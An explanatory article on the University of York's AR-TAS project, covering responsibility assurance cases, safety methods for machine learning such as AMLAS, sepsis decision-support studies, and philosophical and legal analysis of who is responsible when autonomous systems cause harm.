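# AR-TAS: the University of York's research on responsibility for autonomous systems

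## What AR-TAS was and what it built on

Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) was a research project at the University of York, in England, that began in January 2022. It studied responsibility for autonomous systems, which are machines and software that can sense, reason and act without a person controlling each step, such as driverless cars or programs that recommend medical treatment. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers worked together to establish who is responsible when such a system does harm, and to give the people who build and use it a way to show this in advance.

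Suppose a driverless car injures a pedestrian. The engineers who trained the vision software, the manufacturer, the company running the fleet and the passenger may all have contributed, and each can blame the others. The University of York's *About the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project* divides the work into tracing responsibility and allocating it. Tracing means following the car's decision back, as far as possible, to decisions made by designers, engineers, operators or users. Allocating means giving each of them duties across the life of the system, and working out beforehand who would be legally liable and morally responsible for a given outcome.

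### The grant, the people and the plan

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, paid for AR-TAS through its £33.7 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme. The programme had a central hub and several research groups, or "nodes", on topics such as security and verification. In February 2021 UKRI (2021) invited bids for up to four further grants on responsibility, worth £400,000 to £700,000 each and £3 million in total. It asked for methods for identifying who is responsible for an autonomous system, not more general work on how to do research responsibly.

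York announced its £700,000 award, the most a single bidder could get, on 24 November 2021. UKRI required the project to start on 1 January 2022 and last 30 months, and allowed extensions only in exceptional circumstances. AR-TAS was therefore due to end on 30 June 2024. That date may have changed, since a sister project under the same call, the University of Edinburgh's *Making Systems Answer*, ran until 31 October 2024.

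Ibrahim Habli, a computer scientist who specialises in safety-critical systems, led the project. The other investigators were John McDermid, a professor of software engineering; Phillip Morgan, a lawyer who works on accidents and on vicarious liability, where one party is legally responsible for another's wrong; Paul Noordhof, a philosopher who writes about causation; Annette Zimmermann, a philosopher who writes about the politics of AI; and Zoe Porter, an ethicist based in the computer science department. Philippa Ryan joined as a research fellow after years of writing safety arguments for the nuclear, defence and medical industries.

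The University of York's *Project team* also names seven partners, which were to help define and run real-world case studies. Bradford's teaching hospitals, NHS Digital and the company Ufonia came from healthcare, while Horiba Mira and the self-driving firm Wayve came from the car industry. The other two were Sheffield Robotics and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity. A panel of ten outside experts, including four professors of law and two of philosophy, was there to advise.

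The University of York's *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities* set out three levels of work:

- **Conceptual.** Philosophers and lawyers would separate the kinds of responsibility (causal, role, moral and legal) and find where "responsibility gaps" appear, meaning cases in which nobody seems to qualify as responsible.
- **Assurance.** Engineers would adapt the methods they already use to justify confidence in high-risk systems.
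- **Practical.** The team would turn all this into a method that people could follow in design, in deployment and in accident investigations.

Habli described the practical level more bluntly on Sean Riley's podcast episode *AI & Taking Responsibility* in May 2023. Habli said engineers would tell the team that they had no time for the theory and wanted to know exactly what to do.

The main product was to be a "responsibility assurance case". The University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)* describes this as an evidence-based argument that the people behind a system had worked out who is responsible for what, and that their answer was sufficient and complete. Completeness is an ambitious claim, because defending it would mean arguing that someone is responsible for every important harm, including harms nobody has yet imagined.

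### What an assurance case is

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. When that property is acceptable safety, engineers call it a safety case. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe a safety case as a document in which developers explain why a system is safe enough to operate as intended in a defined environment. British law and regulation have long required safety cases in defence, nuclear power and railways, and the NHS in England requires them for health software.

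The argument works downwards from a broad claim to things that somebody can check. For software that advises doctors on drug doses, one branch might run like this:

| Part of the case | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The software is acceptably safe as an adviser to doctors in intensive care. |
| Sub-claim | It does not recommend sudden, large dose changes much more often than doctors make them. |
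| Evidence | A comparison of its recommendations with the doses that doctors gave to past patients. |

A real case has many such branches. It is useful mostly because critics can challenge specific parts of it. A regulator can object that the past patients came from the wrong kind of hospital, that the threshold for a "large" change is too generous, or that a branch is missing.

AR-TAS proposed keeping this structure but changing the top claim to one about who is responsible. A sub-claim might then be that the hospital, and not the individual doctor, must check that the software suits its patients, and the evidence might be a contract or a staff training record. Habli borrowed the method because nobody can strictly prove a system's safety or an allocation of responsibility, so people have to argue for both from evidence. The analogy seems fair up to a point, but dose changes can be counted,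 and it is much less obvious what one would count to show that an allocation of responsibility is sufficient.

### AMLAS and SACE

York already had considerable experience with the safety version. Its Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), a £12 million partnership with Lloyd's Register Foundation, published a method for machine-learning components in February 2021, almost a year before AR-TAS began. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combined a development process with safety case patterns, which are reusable templates for the argument.

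AMLAS has six stages and produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for the machine-learning part of a car's pedestrian emergency braking system. The stages cover safety requirements, data, training, validation and deployment. Developers are expected to go through the stages more than once, because a bad result late in the process may require them to revise an earlier step.

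A machine-learning component can pass its tests and still contribute to an accident when it is used in a car on a busy street. AAIP therefore followed AMLAS with a second method, Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE), which covers the whole system and its surroundings. These include other vehicles, traffic lights and people for a car, and the staff and the rest of the patient's care for a hospital tool. SACE has eight stages, and a developer's AMLAS safety case becomes one part of the larger SACE case, as the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* explains.

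### The sepsis studies

York's work on sepsis is an example of this kind of evidence, and it also shows how the group became interested in responsibility. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the right doses. Researchers at Imperial College London had built the AI Clinician, an experimental program that learned from old patient records to recommend doses of both.

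Habli and colleagues used the AI Clinician as their example in 2020. They noted that a doctor would still make the final decision but could not steer the program's reasoning or see much of it. The program adds little if the doctor works out the answer independently, but if the doctor simply accepts its advice, it is hard to say that the doctor was in control. Habli and colleagues wanted developers and safety engineers included when people assess who is accountable for harm to a patient. They also warned that because the program bases each recommendation on the patient's present state and ignores earlier ones, it might suggest abrupt changes in vasopressor dose, which can be dangerous.

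Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, measured that hazard in a similar model. They first designed a workflow in which the doctor proposes a dose, sees the model's recommendation, and then decides. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers used a list of prompts (omission, commission, late, incorrect) to ask what could go wrong at each step. They found six hazards. For one, a sudden change of dose, they listed 19 possible causes, from a kinked tube to a badly chosen reward in the model's training, and turned the causes inside the model into design requirements.

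The test used the records of 2,160 patients. Jia and colleagues counted a change as large if the dose moved by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute in a single step. (Doctors usually regard any dose above 0.5 as high.)

| Who set the dose | Patients with at least one large change |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors, in the records | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Model modified for safety | 170 (8%) |

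The analysis found a fault, and the redesign removed most of it. But the requirement was that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice", and the modified model still made them for nearly three times as many patients as the doctors did. A regulator would have to judge whether that is close enough. The test also did not assess whether patients would have done better or worse.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) then applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician itself. With expert advice, they defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. They retrained the program with a penalty for each. Across 984,269 data points, doctors had made one of the four decisions 21,489 times. The original program recommended them 20,079 times and the retrained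 one 18,929 times, 12% fewer than the doctors. These counts come from the training data, so they are weaker evidence than a test on new patients. The authors also left out two parts of AMLAS, data management and testing in the field.

Another difficulty with the comparison is that when blood pressure was low, doctors had given no vasopressor and little or no fluid 53.7% of the time, which the study classed as unsafe. Either intensive care doctors routinely make this mistake or the definition includes some reasonable decisions. Festor and colleagues trained models to predict when doctors would act "unsafely", then used an explainability technique called SHAP to estimate how much each patient feature contributed to the predictions. In the low-pressure cases, the "unsafe" decisions were associated with less organ failure and lower lactate, a sign of less severe illness. The researchers suggest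 that doctors may have chosen to tolerate low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

So explainability helped the safety analysis as a check on the definition of a hazard. It explained the doctors' behaviour but gave no direct reason for confidence in the AI Clinician. Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli discussed the wider role of explainability in assuring medical machine learning in a separate 2022 paper, which *Fair by design* (2024) cites.

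Both sepsis papers came from the AAIP, the partnership with Lloyd's Register Foundation, rather than from AR-TAS. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* lists them as outputs of an AAIP project, although the second came out in July 2022, when AR-TAS was already running.

### Shared staff, separate money

AR-TAS shared many of its people with AAIP. McDermid directed AAIP and Habli co-led its research. Porter was an AAIP research associate, and Ryan held a post on both AAIP and AR-TAS. The foundation that paid for AAIP was a partner in AR-TAS, and its director of technologies sat on the expert panel.

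AAIP has since become the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), and McDermid is still its director. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists a single grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, though it also describes the centre as a £10 million partnership. By any of these figures, AR-TAS was small in comparison. A York paper on responsibility from these years could belong to AR-TAS, AAIP or both, and the list of authors will not show which. The acknowledgements are a better guide, because UKRI required its grant holders to credit the TAS programme in their publications. The AR-TAS grant reference is EP/W011239/1.

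### The other responsibility projects

York also contributed to one of the sister projects, Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (RAILS), led by Lars Kunze at Oxford. RAILS studied systems that change after deployment, or whose surroundings change. Richard Hawkins of York, first author of AMLAS, worked on the project's assurance cases, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project*.

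Making Systems Answer, which Shannon Vallor led at Edinburgh, started from the idea that people become more responsible by having to answer to one another. Vallor told Riley that software cannot be answerable by itself, but that the people and organisations in an autonomous system can be. The remaining project appears to have been Computational Agent Responsibility, at Manchester and Leeds. According to the University of Manchester's *Computational Agent Responsibility*, the researchers wanted an account of responsibility that a machine could use in its own decisions and that engineers could formally verify.

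The four teams took more than a year to arrange a joint meeting. Habli thought the delay was healthy, since each team would arrive with ideas it had already worked through. They met in Edinburgh on 10 July 2023, compared preliminary findings and wrote a joint statement. RAi UK's *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI* introduces the statement as the common ground among very different approaches. The teams hoped to start a wider conversation about what matters most in responsibility for autonomous systems, and they promised a longer version with concrete examples. They signed as individual researchers, and the declaration does not bind their universities, their partners or the TAS programme.

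## The four senses of responsibility

After a driverless car injures a pedestrian, "who is responsible?" may mean who caused the injury, whose job it was to prevent it, who has to pay, or who deserves blame. In its conceptual work, AR-TAS mainly tried to distinguish these questions. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) gave the fullest account of these distinctions in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, a journal article whose acknowledgements list only the AR-TAS grant as funding. It appeared in July 2025, about a year after the grant was due to end.

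The article starts from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and breaks down each part. An actor can be an AI-based system, an individual human or an institution, such as a manufacturer or a regulator. Three of the seven kinds of occurrence are the decisions, actions and omissions of people and institutions. AI systems have their own versions of these, marked with a star as a reminder that an inquiry into blame or liability must look beyond the AI system. A decision\* is an output such as a classification or a piece of text, an action\* is a physical manoeuvre, and an omission\* is a failure to produce an output. The seventh kind is a consequence, such as a collision or a death.

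The framework changed considerably before publication. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) first posted it as a preprint, under the same title, in August 2023. That version listed 81 "responsibility strings", one for each combination of actor, sense and occurrence that they considered valid, but gave little guidance on using this vocabulary. In a May 2024 revision, they offered conditions for each sense, a way of drawing cases as diagrams and a rough method for working through them. The notation came from *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), which adapted existing safety-engineering diagrams of people's tasks. Symbols stand for actors, rectangles stand for occurrences, and a label on each arrow gives the kind of responsibility.

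The four senses derive from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Porter and colleagues move causal responsibility from second place in Hart's list to first because they consider it the most general. They also divide moral responsibility in two, following the philosopher Gary Watson. They omit Hart's "capacity-responsibility", the understanding, reasoning and self-control that a responsible person needs, because they assume that the people in their cases have it. The omission seems harmless for an engineer or a ship's officer, but it removes the category in which one would most naturally ask whether an AI system could be responsible.

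### Causes and roles

An actor is causally responsible for an occurrence if the actor was a cause of it, even a minor one. To decide what counts as a cause, the authors suggest the NESS test, under which a cause is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set. They take the test from Hart and the legal scholars Tony Honoré and Richard Wright.

Suppose that two campers each drop a lit match on dry leaves, and that either match alone would have started a forest fire. The NESS test gives a better answer here than a simpler test does, because it counts both matches as causes. The first match, the dry leaves and the air are together sufficient for a fire, but the leaves and the air are not sufficient without the match. The same is true of the second match. Under the simpler test, a match is a cause only if the fire would not have happened without it. Neither match would then count as a cause, because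 the other would have started the fire anyway.

The test can also count something as a cause when it is not one. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and brings a storm, so the falling barometer may look like part of a set that guarantees the storm, although it does not cause the storm. According to a footnote in the 2025 article, cases of this type probably need a more sophisticated account. One option is a counterfactual theory, on which causation depends on whether the effect would still have happened without the supposed cause. Paul Noordhof, who became a co-author after the revised preprint, has defended such a theory in a book, according to the University of York.

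Role-responsibility covers what an actor is supposed to do. It includes tasks, moral duties and legal duties, though an AI system can have only tasks. The other senses have conditions that decide whether a claim of responsibility is true or just. For roles, Porter and colleagues give criteria for judging whether the assignment was a good one:

- **Clarity.** The actor can tell what the role requires.
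- **Fit.** The role suits the context, and the effort is in proportion to the need. Someone designing a system for extreme cold should not have to make it withstand extreme heat.
- **Feasibility.** The actor has the ability and support to do it. Nobody can take over a self-driving car instantly.
- **Consistency.** The role does not conflict with the actor's other duties, as a delivery deadline might conflict with an engineer's duty to make the product safe.

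### Liability and blame

An actor is legally liable when the law can punish them or make them pay compensation. The article concentrates on negligence and criminal liability in common law systems, such as those of England and the United States. An actor is liable for negligence if they owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm falls within the scope of the duty. A crime generally requires a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and a mental element (*mens rea*), such as intention, recklessness or knowledge.

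The authors leave strict criminal liability, which needs no mental element, out of their diagrams, along with liability for helping or encouraging someone else's crime. The omission is awkward because they say both are particularly suited to cases involving AI. Their claim that liability arises only once harm has occurred is also too narrow for some crimes. For example, a shipowner can commit the offence of having a dangerously unsafe ship before anyone is hurt.

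Moral responsibility comes in two stages. An occurrence is morally *attributable* to an actor who meets three conditions:

1. The actor was a cause of it.
2. The actor could practically have chosen not to be, for example because nobody was coercing them (the control condition).
3. The actor was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences (the knowledge condition).

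It is then fair to ask the actor for their reasons, which may be good. Moral *accountability*, which involves deserving blame or resentment, also requires that the actor fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people generally owe one another.

| To establish this | One must also establish |
| --- | --- |
| Legal liability | Causal responsibility and a legal duty |
| Moral attributability | Causal responsibility |
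| Moral accountability | Attributability, and a moral duty or general moral standard that the actor failed to meet |

These requirements are necessary but not sufficient, and Porter and colleagues give examples of institutions that overlook this. NHS England has advised people investigating patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because it suggests blame. Porter and colleagues reply that a cause may be blameless, and that investigators who avoid discussing causes will learn less. In the preprint, they also criticised a UNESCO recommendation that ethical responsibility and liability should "always" be attributable to people according to their role in an AI system's life cycle. A system can do harm in an unexpected way even when everyone with a role in its life cycle has performed it properly.

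### The ship collision

An invented accident illustrates the method. A crewless cargo ship is sailing between two ports under the control of an operator on shore. The operator sees that it is going to hit a crewed vessel, but the connection drops before they can send a command. The ship switches to autonomous operation, as its designers intended.

It is raining hard and salt covers the ship's camera lenses, which nobody has maintained well enough. A neural network on the ship combines the camera images with lidar, radar and echo-sounder data to classify obstacles. Its developers trained it to cope with one poor source of data, but these images are exceptionally bad and it cannot classify another vessel in time, so the ship does not change course. The other vessel's crew expect the ship to obey the international collision rules. By the time they realise it will not, it is too late to get out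 of the way, and several of them die.

The method first identifies causes, working back from the deaths. In the preprint, Porter and colleagues applied the NESS test and found that the lost connection, the missing command, the neglected cameras and the software's failure were all necessary elements of a sufficient set. Strictly, the first two pass the test as members of separate sets, because the missing command adds nothing once the connection has gone. The researchers left out other causes, including the weather, "as a matter of judgement".

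The next sense is role responsibility. The collision-avoidance system had the tasks of classifying the vessel and finding a safe course. The 2025 article assumes that six human or institutional actors had legal duties: the communications provider, the operator, the shipowner, the ship's manufacturer, the camera manufacturer and the company that developed the collision-avoidance system. It is hard to say what the developer's duty required, because machine learning engineers do not write complete instructions for recognising a vessel, and the software will always fail to recognise some obstacles. Porter and colleagues ask when the engineers would have done enough, and deliberately leave the question open.

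For civil liability, a lawyer would ask whether each actor breached its duty:

| Actor | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Communications provider | Did it maintain the service and supply suitable equipment? |
| Shipowner | Did it have the cameras inspected and maintained? |
| Camera manufacturer | Did it allow for regular exposure to salt water? |
| Ship's manufacturer | Did it install the cameras correctly and explain how to maintain them? |
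| Developer of the collision-avoidance system | Did it allow for foreseeable conditions at sea? |

The authors expect that tracing the software's failure to a mistake by a particular person or company could be extremely complicated. A claimant might therefore focus on the cameras, where the case is easier to prove, and the authors' diagram shows a claim against the ship's manufacturer succeeding. That seems realistic, but it means liability may depend on which failure left the best evidence. Prosecutors could also consider manslaughter charges if a breach of duty was gross. The owner might be guilty of breaking the collision rules, even without any mental element, unless it could show it took all reasonable precautions.

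The missing command was a cause of the deaths, and sending it was part of the operator's role. But the connection had gone, so the operator could not practically have chosen to send it. Because the control condition for moral responsibility is not met, the missing command is not morally attributable to the operator, and they cannot deserve blame for it.

Porter and colleagues then ask whether the operator could have done something else, such as warning the other vessel. If so, the operator might still be accountable for the deaths, provided they had a moral duty to do it and it would have made a difference. A warning that came too late for the crew to turn, for example, would not have saved them.

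The authors think the shipowner probably foresaw that neglecting the cameras would make a collision more likely. They are less definite about the ship's manufacturer, which had decided that the collision-avoidance system was safe to use. Their answer depends on whether its staff could have recognised how serious the software's limits were, and whether anyone had put them under duress.

### Whether an AI system can be responsible

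Under the framework, the ship's software can never be legally or morally responsible. The legal part of this matches current law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm caused by AI. The law firm Freshfields reports that the statement's reasoning starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable.

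Some philosophers have argued that AI systems are not morally responsible because they lack sentience, consciousness, understanding or reasons of their own. Porter and colleagues instead argue that AI systems are "non-voluntary" because they "cannot choose not to act as they do". Ryan, Porter and colleagues go further in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, saying that an AI actor "has no agency".

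Neither paper does much to defend this. The control condition requires only that a person could practically have chosen otherwise. Navigation software also selects one course from several, and the authors do not explain why that falls short of choosing. Perhaps it is because the software's training and inputs fix what it will do. But some philosophers think that genes, upbringing and circumstances fix what people do, and many of those philosophers still hold people responsible. Or perhaps it is because the software does not understand what it is choosing, in which case the argument depends on understanding and not on voluntariness. The exclusion may well be right for the systems the authors have in mind, but the reason they give does not establish it.

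It might seem inconsistent to call a company a moral agent but not software, since neither has a mind. In the preprint, Porter and colleagues acknowledged this problem and answered that a company's moral agency is ultimately that of its members, who can choose and understand. This answer is consistent, but it is less clear what follows when no single member had both the control and the knowledge that moral responsibility requires.

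Some writers want to hold machines responsible. *The AI Responsibility Dilemma* describes a proposal by Danks and Kirby, who borrow medieval ideas about intellect and will. If a driverless taxi selects an option its developer did not expect, they attribute the result mainly to the taxi's "will" and hold the taxi responsible. The post objects that developers could then escape liability by designing their systems in particular ways. An article on AIhub likewise warns that confusing a machine's ability to work independently with moral agency helps people deflect responsibility.

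Porter and colleagues share this worry. It is a good reason not to excuse developers, but it does not show that a machine could never be responsible. Under their framework, several actors can be responsible for the same death, so holding the machine responsible would not automatically relieve anyone else of responsibility.

### Liability without causation

Vicarious liability is a clear exception to the claim that liability requires causal responsibility. A hospital is usually liable when a nurse it employs negligently injures a patient, even if it hired, trained and supervised the nurse properly. Ryan and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2025 article, state that an actor can be vicariously responsible "without causal contribution".

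In the preprint, Porter and colleagues conceded that vicarious liability was "a little more complicated". The 2025 article leaves it out of the diagrams but still lists causation as a necessary condition of liability. The framework gives conditions for a single Actor A, and when A is an employer, A can be vicariously liable without having caused the harm or breached a legal duty of its own. The causation condition would hold if it required only that somebody caused the harm, not necessarily the party who pays.

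This could matter in the ship case, where the operator's employer could be liable if the operator negligently failed to warn the other vessel. The employer would probably have more money or better insurance, but someone who looked only for actors that had caused the collision might miss it. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* lists vicarious liability among the less straightforward issues the Taskforce considers. The final statement also covers duties an organisation cannot delegate in more detail than the draft, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Such a duty can make an organisation liable for a contractor's mistake.

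### Causes without weights

The NESS test has no minimum size for a cause. The shipowner's neglect of the cameras counts as a cause of the deaths, and so does the other captain's decision to sail that day. Porter and colleagues chose this to avoid debates about which cause matters most. They say users can add weights later and decide whether a larger causal contribution should mean more liability or blame. They mention several ways to measure causal contribution, but do not recommend one or try any of them on the collision.

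The analysis therefore depends mostly on which causes someone chooses to include in the diagrams. The paper leaves out regulators, legislators and certification bodies to keep its diagrams manageable, which is reasonable for a demonstration. In a real investigation, the same omission could benefit one of those bodies by leaving its role unexamined.

There is also evidence that people weigh the causes for themselves. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked participants to judge how far people and AI systems had caused a harmful outcome. When the human and the AI swapped roles, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even when both had performed the same action. They also judged the AI's developer to be a major cause despite its distance from the harm, and this reduced how much causality they attributed to the human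 user but not to the AI. If readers of a responsibility diagram think the same way, adding the developer could make the operator look less important, even though the arrows to the operator are unchanged.

Ryan and colleagues planned to study causal contribution in more depth, including how severe and how likely an effect is. *Evidencing responsibility* says that they have still not explored the relative size of contributions, and that both philosophers and safety practitioners disagree a great deal about the subject.

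## Responsibility gaps, liability and unfair blame

In the ship collision, somebody had neglected the cameras. The case is harder when everybody did their job properly and the system still hurt someone. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021), a doctoral thesis completed shortly before AR-TAS began, describes an imaginary care home where robots help residents to stand up, adapting their speed and pressure to each person. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Specialists in ageing and physical therapy had helped to develop the robots, and nobody foresaw the accident.

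### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers think that nobody is morally responsible in cases like this. Their argument has three premises:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and enough knowledge of what might happen.
2. A learning system can do harm that nobody controlled or foresaw, even when nobody was negligent.
3. The system cannot be morally responsible itself.

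If all three are true, some harms have no morally responsible person. Andreas Matthias made this argument about machines that learn in 2004, and Robert Sparrow made a similar one about autonomous weapons in 2007. At York, Porter, Habli and two colleagues took up the problem in 2018. In 2020, "Mind the gaps", whose authors included Porter, Habli, McDermid and Morgan, discussed this responsibility gap alongside two other gaps. Engineers may be unable to specify completely what a system should do (a "semantic gap"), and victims may be unable to get compensation (a "liability gap").

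Porter's thesis describes three ways a system can be independent of people. Nobody directly intervenes in what it does, nobody watches it continuously, and nobody has given it explicit instructions for every situation. The first two reduce control, while the third makes the system's behaviour harder to foresee.

Porter accepts that people sometimes lack the usual control and knowledge, but denies that this leaves nobody responsible. When people delegate a task to a system, responsibility traces back to their decision to delegate. Tom's injury would be attributable to whoever chose to use the robot in the care home and to the people who designed and approved it for that purpose. They would deserve blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the robot did not justify the risk to residents.

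It is not obvious why delegation should override the usual conditions for responsibility. If the manager could not have foreseen the injury, the earlier decision to use the robot can make the manager responsible only if the manager knew that the robot might hurt someone in some way. A manager would probably know this about any machine that lifts frail people. But then the manager seems to be responsible for taking a known risk, not for this particular injury. If the control and knowledge conditions that Porter and colleagues set out in 2025 were applied strictly, the decision to use the robot would likewise be attributable to the manager, but the injury might be attributable to nobody.

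Porter treats the "problem of many hands" separately from responsibility gaps. With many hands, several people may have had enough control and knowledge, but so many contributed that it is extremely difficult to trace responsibility fairly to any one of them. The ship collision is mostly a problem of this kind. Better records of who decided what would help in that case, but not with Tom's injury, which nobody foresaw.

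Some philosophers see an advantage in responsibility gaps. Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring argued in 2023 that it can be bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing, which is one reason to prefer an automated decision for which nobody is responsible. This benefits the person who would otherwise have had to decide. Porter is more concerned with the person harmed, and thinks justice requires a way of tracing harms to the right people. These views are partly compatible, because a gap could be good for a doctor and bad for a patient who wants an answer. The argument for gaps also gives no reason to deny the patient compensation, which could come from someone who did nothing wrong.

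### Explaining and being held responsible

People who call for "accountability" may want an explanation, or they may want someone to face the consequences. In *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, a short comment article with funding from AR-TAS and AAIP, Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) argue that these often fall to different parties. After an accident, for example, an employee may have to give evidence in court even though only the employer owed the victim a legal duty.

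The article distinguishes three kinds of explanation, using software that recommends insulin:

- **Descriptive.** The system recommended insulin.
- **Causal.** The insulin lowered the patient's glucose.
- **Normative.** Insulin was the right treatment because simpler ones had failed and it was likely to preserve life.

Explainability techniques, such as the one in the sepsis work, can help people describe roughly how a model reached its output, but they cannot show that the recommendation was good. Developers and users have to justify the recommendation themselves, and Porter and colleagues warn that some may use technical data to avoid doing so.

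Moral judgement depends mostly on such reasons. If engineers diligently fit automatic emergency braking to a car, for reasons that the people affected could not reasonably reject, it would be unfair to blame the engineers for a rare injury. Legal liability often requires less than moral blame does. Under strict liability, which does not depend on fault, a defendant may have to pay without any inquiry into whether the conduct was justified.

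Blame and compensation also require different information, according to *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* (2026), and settling one does not settle the other. In Tom's case, blame depends on what the designers and the manager could have known, which may be impossible to establish. But a rule that the manufacturer pays for injuries its robots cause would still compensate Tom.

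### Suing over an AI system

Phillip Morgan, the lawyer on AR-TAS, edited a 2023 book on accidents involving autonomous systems and the law of tort, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. Morgan also edited *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence* with Ernest Lim. The practical difficulties are clearest in a medical paper that Morgan co-wrote. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, compare the people a patient in England could sue when software contributes to an injury:

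| Defendant | Legal route | Main difficulty for the patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | Negligence | Showing that the doctor's care was below standard, usually the easiest claim to prove |
| Hospital | Vicarious liability | Showing first that an employee was at fault |
| Hospital | Its own negligence | Showing a wider failure, for example in staff training |
| Developer | Negligence | Proving a fault, and its causal link to the injury, from further up the chain |
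| Developer | Strict product liability | Showing that the software counts as a product and was defective |

Under strict product liability, the patient does not have to prove that the developer was careless, but must still identify a defect and show that it caused the harm, which may require expensive experts when the system is opaque. The governing statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, also predates modern software and appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. It assesses a product's safety at the time of supply, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count. It also gives producers a defence based on the state of scientific knowledge when the product was supplied.

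Vicarious liability gives the patient a defendant who can pay, but according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, summarised in Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does. A human employee must have acted wrongfully while using it. Lawton and colleagues consider a future in which courts treat the system as a member of the clinical team, so that its "conduct" counts as that of its developer or the hospital. A court would then need a standard to judge it by. Developers might say that the standard of a reasonable doctor is too high, but they would be admitting that their system gives worse advice than a doctor, and few hospitals would want to buy it.

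The Taskforce is more optimistic than the York researchers. It concluded that the existing law of contract and negligence can deal with AI, and that courts can handle difficult questions of causation, for example by asking whether a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the Taskforce asked whether English law can make someone liable, while the York group was mainly worried that the wrong person would be held liable.

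### A doctor follows or overrides the software

Suppose a pregnant woman has a vertical scar from an earlier caesarean at 26 weeks, which is a well-established reason to advise against a vaginal birth, but the software recommends one.

If the doctor follows the recommendation and the patient is injured, a claim against the doctor is fairly simple, because the scar was in the notes and other doctors can testify that they would have advised a caesarean. The hospital will probably pay, but only after a finding that the doctor was at fault. In theory the doctor could then ask the developer for a contribution under a 1978 Act. The doctor would have to prove that the developer was also liable to the patient, with all the difficulties above, and the developer's contract may have excluded such claims.

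If the doctor overrides the software and the patient has a complication from the caesarean, the doctor has a good defence. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision, and here it would. Even so, the patient's lawyer can ask why the doctor rejected the software's advice. That question is harder to answer when the recommendation was merely doubtful, which is probably more common.

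Lawton and colleagues call the doctor in this position a "liability sink", by analogy with a heat sink, which draws heat away from a machine. The doctor absorbs liability for a recommendation without any control over how the software reached it. They compare the doctor to a Tesla driver. In many collisions, Tesla's Autopilot switched off less than a second before impact. The driver had no time to take over but would probably still be liable in the UK. According to Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025), researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin described a similar "no-win" position for American doctors.

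The idea is close to the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The term covers public and moral blame as well as legal fault, so an operator could be a moral crumple zone without being sued.

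Lawton and colleagues also worry about doctors who blame themselves. Doctors involved in serious errors can develop depression or post-traumatic stress, and many cope partly by learning from what happened. That is difficult if nobody can explain why the software made a mistake, and the main lesson may be to stop using the software.

The argument is less convincing for the caesarean than for a hidden fault. A doctor who ignores a scar in the notes has made a mistake, whatever the software recommended, and it seems fair to hold the doctor liable. But if the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and the developer never told the hospital, a doctor who trusted it may not have been negligent, provided any competent doctor would have done the same. The likely result is then a liability gap, where the patient struggles to recover anything, rather than a liability sink.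 A doctor would be a sink in the unfair sense if a court expected too much of doctors who use AI, or if the doctor had to settle or endure a claim that should have been made against someone else. Both could happen, but very few cases about AI have reached the courts.

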